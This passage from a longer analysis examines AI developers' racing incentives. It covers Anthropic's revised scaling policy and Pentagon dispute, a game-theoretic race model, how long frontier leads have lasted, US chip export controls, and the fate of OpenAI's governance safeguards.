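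Karnofsky, who led the revision, thought a pause to meet such a standard could last years and would be a bad idea for Anthropic on its merits. He also said that the old policy had put pressure on risk assessments, because declaring a model dangerous would oblige the company to do something extremely costly. Events in February 2026 show how that pressure could work. According to its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) judged on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace a junior researcher, but added that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped the junior-researcher threshold and kept only the higher one, about doubling the pace of progress.

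Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken a promise. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. He also quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had once scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger replied that the conditions had been clear and that he had never claimed they couldn't change, but outsiders get little protection from conditions that the company can remove when they become inconvenient.

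Karnofsky admitted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its policy was binding, but said the company had always reserved the right to revise it and that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He wanted people to judge the new rules on their merits rather than assume any change was dishonourable. A commenter pointed out that he stood to become very rich through his marriage if Anthropic went public. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

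Many critics didn't want Anthropic to keep the old rule. Habryka thought the original policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company to face consequences for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had broken the old rule, and concluded that only "statements of intent" remained. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never believed in the policy.

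Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first and then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic could have kept its pause promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly, and they preferred the last. In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover some models that the company uses only internally, and explain why the benefits of continuing justify the risks. But Anthropic still does most of the assessment itself. The February version required an outside review only if the model was highly capable and the public report left out important information. Since April, according to Anthropic's policy log, the separate trust that helps oversee the company can also request one.

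The policy's defenders are probably right that a company under this much competitive pressure would not have kept the promise, but then the promise was much less reliable between 2023 and 2026 than Anthropic let people believe. The revision is also evidence against the race to the top. Rivals copied the parts of the policy that did not threaten their competitive position, such as tests, filters and published frameworks. Once further safeguards would have made a developer fall behind, Anthropic did not expect rivals to adopt them, so it stopped promising to adopt them first.

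In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. The same month it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was skilled at cyberattacks, a category the revised policy doesn't include. Anthropic can therefore still show restraint without a rule requiring it. But selected companies were using the model and development continued, so Anthropic gave up much less than it would have under the pause it had once promised.

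### The refusal to relax limits on military use

The same month it dropped the pause promise, Anthropic refused to give up two other limits, both on how the Pentagon could use Claude. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States.

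The talks failed, and the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in work for the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk, and the results so far conflict. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government, calling the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing military work. The dissenting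 judge said the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Anthropic then asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse thought the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

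This is the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a serious loss for a principle. Even Mowshowitz, who no longer trusts its promises about the future, gives it credit here, and he has more faith in a stand a company takes now than in one it promises to take later. But the two decisions in February were less contradictory than they look. The Pentagon contract was worth about 2% of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a quarter. Anthropic gave up government work and official favour, but it could still train the strongest models and stay at the frontier, which a long pause would have prevented.

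The refusal may not have changed what the military does with AI, since the Pentagon can buy models from other companies, but it did put the issue before Congress. Feiner (2026) reports in *Senate Democrats are trying to ‘codify’ Anthropic’s red lines on autonomous weapons* that Senator Adam Schiff is leading an attempt to write the company's limits into law.

### Lobbying for rules and over their wording

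Anthropic supports more regulation than most of its competitors. It was the only major AI company that didn't outright reject SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) notes that a rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation. Anthropic also broke with other technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal for independent risk assessments every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

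But the company has also tried to soften AI rules. Critics complain that it asked California's legislators to change SB 1047 so that the state could not enforce it until harm had occurred. The governor vetoed the bill despite the company's changes. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

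It is strange for Anthropic to ask a government to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. Eight months earlier, it had given the lack of clear evidence about its own models as a reason for abandoning its promise to pause. If the company that built a model can't tell whether it is dangerous, a court is unlikely to find proof in time.

Meanwhile three senators, including the Republican majority leader, were working on a bipartisan safety bill. In September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that people involved thought it was the only such bill with a chance of passing before 2027. In October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl News report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. Anthropic's own draft suggests that it did not want a stronger bill. Williams and Freund had argued earlier in the year that if Anthropic blames a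 collective action problem, it should do more to push for stronger rules. Anthropic's record on this bill falls short of that.

Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver fits the company's reasoning much better. Anthropic needs a lawful way to discuss safeguards with its rivals because its revised policy makes its willingness to delay depend largely on what it knows about those safeguards. Competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce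 opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Before the Pentagon dispute began, Leicht saw a deeper conflict between Anthropic's political campaigning and its ability to warn the world about a dangerous model. A frontier developer is one of the few organisations that could give such a warning credibly, because it has the evidence and a commercial reason not to exaggerate. But the more Anthropic campaigns for particular laws, the more easily its opponents can dismiss its warnings as lobbying. He advised the company to get less involved in politics and concentrate on providing reliable information. One warning that reached Congress in 2026 came from a researcher resigning from Anthropic who, according to Gold, said that many AI developers sincerely think AI could wipe out humanity before 2030.

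### Judging Anthropic against a world without it

Anthropic's defenders can say that critics should compare it with the frontier as it would be without Anthropic, rather than with an ideal company. Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI would still be building large models. The first scaling policy would have come later, or from a company with less interest in it. Fewer people would have worked on filters against biological weapons. Perhaps no frontier company would have endorsed SB 53, refused the Pentagon or published risk reports on internal models. On this view, Anthropic made the race somewhat faster but much safer, and its openness about the pause promise is a good sign.

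The case against staying at the frontier is that Anthropic changed its understanding with supporters when that understanding threatened its position. First it stopped holding back its best models, and then it withdrew the promise to pause. Its founders had justified the company by saying they would be more careful than the alternative. But if Anthropic goes ahead whenever a careless rival does, the rival sets the pace whether or not Anthropic takes part, and Anthropic can be more careful only in ways that still let it keep up.

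The criticism is stronger than the defence on the most important question, whether a careful developer will stop when it should. The defence is stronger on everything short of stopping, because filters and published risk assessments have some value even if no one ever pauses, and Anthropic accepted a real loss over military use. The premise that its founders are more careful than others has held so far, but it has not been tested where caution would lose them the lead, and they have withdrawn the promise that would have tested it.

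Several of the largest effects depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more cautious, or lost more arguments and left for Google. Without the rumour about Claude, OpenAI might have launched ChatGPT a little later, and Google might then have kept its slower reviews for longer. Someone else would probably have written a scaling policy, but perhaps without a promise to pause that critics could hold them to. Nobody can separate Anthropic's effect on its rivals' speed from the effects of cheaper computing and better algorithms, because all of them grew together. It is therefore uncertain whether Anthropic's overall effect has been good or bad. Someone who thinks a few months of delay matter more than better safeguards can accept every fact about the company's record and still conclude that it should not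 have been founded.

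## Unstated premises about rivals

Most of the arguments so far depend on two usually unstated claims about competitors. One is that rivals will carry on as before, whatever the decision-maker does. The other is that a lead will last long enough to be useful for safety. The table shows how much each argument depends on them.

| Argument | Rivals will not respond | A lead will last |
|---|---|---|
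| Share AI with everyone | Moderately | Lightly, but heavily if the laboratory plans to close later |
| End the danger with one decisive act | Heavily | Heavily |
| Larger models will keep improving | Not for the forecast, moderately for acting on it | Not at all |
| Release AI in steps | Heavily | Moderately, if the developer plans to slow down later |
| Build AGI while chips are scarce | Heavily | Lightly |
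| A careful developer should come first | Heavily | Heavily |
| A careful developer should stay level | Heavily | Lightly |

MIRI's scenario relies most heavily on both claims, because its careful project must have time for a substantial amount of safety work and competitors must not hurry when they learn of its plans. The forecast about larger models needs neither claim, since a model's loss doesn't depend on how Google reacts to it, and this probably helped the forecast hold.

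### How a race trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of what happens when rivals do respond. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

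A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The size of µ determines whether skill or recklessness decides the race. When µ is large, differences in skill outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting corners. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

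Suppose there are two teams (n = 2), with e = 1 and µ = 2. If each team knows only its own capability c, then in equilibrium each chooses a safety level of s = c / (en − e + 1), which here is half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.2 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.6 and, if it wins, has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is one in three.

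Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the second team's is 0.9. The leader is ahead by 0.3, and at this level of enmity the highest safety level it can choose and still stay ahead is 0.3. If it chose 0.5, its score would fall to 0.7, and the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2. So the leader takes a 70% risk of disaster to stay ahead. Over all possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is five in twelve, or 42%.

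The formulas give these chances of disaster for larger races, with e and µ unchanged:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The zero risk for two teams that know nothing is fragile, because they are exactly at the point where cutting corners stops being worthwhile. If µ were 1 instead of 2, their risk would be 50%. Even so, a third team makes this race more dangerous even if it is no more reckless than the first two, because all three then choose less safety. A founder who asks only whether the new laboratory will be careful overlooks this effect.

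More teams don't always add risk. If µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely wins against four others. Less enmity always lowers the risk. With two teams and µ at 2, halving enmity reduces the risk from 33% to 19% when capabilities are private and from 42% to 23% when they are public.

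### What the model leaves out

These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure µ or e for real laboratories. Teams in the model also choose only once, so they can't watch each other, retaliate or build trust. The number of teams is fixed, which leaves out the pattern in which distrust of one laboratory leads to the founding of the next. The model also assumes that one winner takes everything, although so far several developers have shared the frontier.

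Later models relax some of these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) splits the race into many steps. At each step, a team either takes precautions or skips them and moves faster. In the basic version, the risk falls only on the team that skipped them, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors had assumed that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a network, so the result can depend on who competes with whom.

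Newer papers disagree about whether greater danger makes racers more careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe hurts both sides whoever causes it, so it cancels out when each side decides whether to move first, and a bigger danger produces no extra caution. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and a low risk sustains perpetual racing while a high risk rules it out. Whether danger leads to caution depends mainly on whether a firm believes that its own restraint lowers the risk it faces. Restraint gains very little if the rival would build the same dangerous system next month.

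Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace. The 2013 result that information increases danger applies to a race with one move, where information shows the leader how small its margin is. When firms move repeatedly, information also lets each of them check that the other is still holding back. Real developers move repeatedly, so the newer result is probably the better guide, and it supports telling competitors about safeguards and capabilities.

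*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind led to their unsafe choices, which a taste for risk alone could not explain. The participants had far less at stake than a company's executives do, but the result fits OpenAI's decision to rush out ChatGPT because of a rumour about Anthropic.

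*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for an American race against China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. This reasoning assumes that one country's choice does not affect the other's. The paper argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, so a country that races may create the competitor it feared. How much this matters depends on how committed the opponent already is, which outsiders can rarely tell.

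In practice, the premise that rivals will not respond has clearly failed. Google responded to ChatGPT, and people have founded one rival laboratory after another.

### How long a lead has lasted

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of what models can do. GPT-4 led that index for 352 days, and the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks. A model can also lose first place to a better one from its own developer, so the next table uses Epoch AI's scores and release dates to show how long it took a different company to match or beat each model.

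| Model | Released | First rival to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 84 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
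| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |

Since GPT-4, a rival has typically taken about three months or less to overtake the leading model. Some of the margins were tiny, such as GPT-5.2's win over Gemini 3 Pro by about a third of a point, which is well within the margin of error. Some leads would be longer if overtaking required a larger margin.

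A laboratory's lead can also be hard to judge from release dates. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it had the model for about 18 months before a competitor released a better one. Leading developers again have stronger models that they have not released, so their private leads may be longer than three months, although their rivals have unreleased models too.

Of these leads, only GPT-4's was long enough for the six months of safety work in Nick Bostrom's example, and OpenAI's use of that year is not encouraging. In 2024 several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading laboratories, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, they were concerned that deployment schedules were taking precedence over safety. Theirs is only one side of the story, but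 the long lead evidently did not remove the pressure to hurry.

A three-month lead may become more valuable as AI does more of the research, because the leading laboratory could do more safety work each week. But its rivals would also speed up and could close the gap in fewer weeks.

### How far open and Chinese models trail

The measured gap between open and closed models depends a good deal on the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier on its general index by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth.

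Hacking ability matters more for security than a general score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months, so it isn't certain the gap is still closing.

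Epoch AI found that Chinese models, whether open or closed, have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum gap of four months and a maximum of 14. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Google matched GPT-5 in just over three months, but on Epoch AI's scores no Chinese model did so until April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release.

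Claims that a rival has caught up within days deserve suspicion. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* says that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Claude Opus 4.6, and that many people on social media called it a cheaper version of the same thing. But Epoch AI scores GLM-5 nine points lower than Opus 4.6, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

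A gap of this size leaves time for some practical work but not for a research programme. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same capabilities. Defenders have to be quick, because in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

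The seven-month lead over Chinese developers also belongs to American developers as a group. A single company that stopped for seven months would lose its place to another American company after about three. If the leading American laboratories slowed down together, as their heads said in September 2026 that they wanted to, they would have more than twice that long before a Chinese developer caught up.

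### Export controls as an attempt to create a lead

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department's stated reason was that China was using such technology for advanced weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had given a more general reason. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

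The argument for denying China advanced chips is that frontier AI needs them and the United States and its allies control the supply, so cutting China off will keep its AI behind. Like the laboratories' arguments, it holds only if rivals don't adapt and the lead lasts.

Nvidia, an American company, was the first to adapt, designing slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within U.S. export limits. DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, to train the model behind its January 2025 success. The Commerce Department banned those chips in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed another, the H20.

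American policy then became less consistent. The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. Allowing these sales meant giving up part of the American lead, so by then the government clearly had important aims other than making that lead as large as possible.

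Some buyers have ignored the rules. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) adds that lawmakers worry about middlemen in Southeast Asia and about Chinese companies using restricted chips remotely. Senators also questioned Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

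Reasonable evidence suggests that the controls hurt Chinese developers anyway. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American.

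Other evidence suggests that the lead is not growing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap fell to 6% in June 2026, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Bloomberg's analysts noted that American laboratories rely on plentiful Nvidia chips, while Chinese ones have become more efficient. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October, though a state newspaper has an obvious interest in reporting a small gap. Percentages can also mislead because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a benchmark, so a model that is 3% behind can still need many months to catch up.

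Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. American companies also had more money and an earlier start, which might have kept them ahead by several months anyway. The controls most likely made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers and kept the gap somewhat wider than it would have been. They also gave those developers a strong reason to learn to do more with fewer chips, a skill that will remain useful if the controls end. So the premise that a lead will last has partly held for the United States, but it has failed for individual companies since GPT-4.

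### When rivals' reactions help

Rivals can also respond in ways that make a race safer, as when other developers copied parts of Anthropic's first scaling policy. If a careful developer improved the safety of only its own models, its founders would have much less benefit to weigh against the harm of speeding up the race.

In the 2013 model, the risk can fall when teams copy a better safety method. Suppose every team adopts a method that gives the same safety for half the loss of speed. The score becomes c − s/2, which has the same effect as doubling µ. In the example with two teams, the risk falls from 33% to 8% if capabilities are private and from 42% to 23% if they are public. This happens because caution now slows each team less, so no team has to become kinder or trust the others.

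This is a strong reason to publish safety methods. It doesn't apply to pauses, because pausing means losing almost the whole lead, and one company can't reduce that loss by going first.

Pauses need a different kind of response from rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* explains its experiment with a model in which some players always develop safely, some never do, and others do so only if their opponent does. If enough real developers are like this last group, one company's restraint can spread, provided the others can see it. OpenAI's leaders apparently didn't know about Anthropic's restraint over Claude in 2022, so they could not copy it.

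## Unstated premises about the decision-maker

A developer that is right about its rivals can still go wrong because it changes. Most of the arguments assume that the developer will keep its purpose as its money and staff grow, and that it can stop or change course if its argument proves wrong. Founders seldom state either premise, but OpenAI's founders worried about both and wrote down a series of safeguards. What happened to those safeguards is the best evidence on whether the premises hold.

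### The safeguards of 2015 and 2018

In June 2015 Sam Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and that five people should decide how to use it for the good of the world whenever that was unclear. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he suggested himself, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. He thought that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on the governing board. He also wanted to reward researchers with shares in Y Combinator's start-ups so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built.

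By November Altman was planning a non-profit with himself, Musk, Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders on the board. A planned bylaw would require the board's consent to release dangerous technology, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to it. The bylaw covered only releases, so staff could have trained a dangerous system or used it inside the laboratory without asking the board. Altman later became chief executive while sitting on the board, which his first plan had advised against.

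Within two years, financial motives were competing with the founders' purpose. In September 2017, while negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Greg Brockman admitted to him and Altman, in a message OpenAI later published, that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They said they had not challenged Musk's demand for control because they were content with their own shares. They also disagreed with Musk that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual".

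In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This commitment dealt directly with the danger of a race, but OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough, and admit that it was losing. The same document says that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge, so people it had hired to win would have to recognise when they should help someone else win.

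OpenAI has never stepped aside for anyone. Anthropic might look like a candidate, but OpenAI could answer that Anthropic's lead was small and that OpenAI's own work was just as careful. Euronews (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside.

OpenAI now prefers restraint that applies to everyone. In September 2026 its head of policy said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Shared limits could achieve more than one company's withdrawal, but unlike the promise in OpenAI's Charter, they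 depend on rivals' agreement.

### The capped-profit company and the board crisis

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company to take investors' money, and the non-profit kept control of it. The company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could earn at most $1 billion and the non-profit would get the rest. A reply to Musk from October 2022, which OpenAI has also published, says the structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". But using this power would have wiped out the savings of the employees the board needed to carry out a safer plan.

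The board used a much more ordinary power on 17 November 2023, when it fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put that sale in doubt.

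An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the firing, so the crisis doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous project. But it does show that a board can have the legal authority to replace a chief executive and still be unable to do it. The directors made their position worse by explaining so little, and might have kept more support if they could have pointed to a specific danger. Even then, they would have had only days to convince employees who would lose a great deal of money by agreeing.

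Two Harvard scholars, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, think the OpenAI directors' attempt to remove Sam Altman achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, while several leading safety researchers and the directors who had distrusted him left. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports that Fried and Reiter compare the case with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever overrode them and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

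Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have given guardians of a mission this kind of power over investors, and the third is Anthropic. Two bad outcomes are weak evidence that the arrangement always backfires, but both show that the people who supply the money or the work can retaliate.

### The promised computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to that July.

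The promise was smaller than it sounded because it referred to a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 0.25% after four. The team apparently didn't get even that much. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%.

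By then Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. That can be sensible, but once safety work has no separate budget, nobody outside the company can check how much computing power it gets.

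OpenAI's handling of the chips it had promised its own researchers is clearer evidence than the board crisis against the premise that its purpose would last. Nobody disputed the aim, and handing over the chips was a modest sacrifice compared with stopping a project, though OpenAI also needed them for its products.

### The restructuring of 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

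The committee's power goes further than the 2015 plan, because it can also require changes to safety procedures. But Stokel-Walker notes that Altman, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told him that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. But she worried that many directors sit on both boards, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's meetings but has no vote.

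Fried doubts that much has changed. He told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if it got in the way of selling shares to the public. The main improvement since 2023 is that a state attorney general can now enforce some of the safeguards, which helps if the company ignores its foundation but can't stop the staff from leaving.

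OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission. In 2023 it had described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to make money, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). The deletion is part of a longer series of changes, described in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). Fried thinks it matters little because the attorneys general still require the foundation to attend to safety. He is probably right about the law, but OpenAI's repeated rewording makes it hard to hold the company to its purpose.

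Another safeguard ended in 2026. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had originally excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built it. The board could therefore, in principle, have kept the most powerful system from OpenAI's biggest investor. The clause had ended by April, when Willison (2026) traced its history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

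### What the court decided about OpenAI's purpose

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, seeking damages for OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman's removal from the board. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose.

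OpenAI argued in its defence that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't control it. The emails support much of this. In November 2015 Musk thought an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. In 2017 he agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and then demanded a majority of the shares, initial control and to be chief executive. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for this purpose. According to OpenAI, its other leaders refused because Musk's terms could have given one person control of AGI.

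OpenAI also argues that the changes served the mission, because building AGI required billions of dollars that it couldn't raise as a non-profit. Musk had given $38 million. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the foundation's 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion, far more than it could plausibly have raised in donations.

This is a strong case against Musk and a fair one for having some kind of for-profit company, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's purpose survived. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it they should try their best to remain a non-profit. At the trial he disclosed that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion. He may still want what he wanted in 2018, but he would now lose a great deal of money if the company had to give up its lead for safety.

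### DeepMind inside Google

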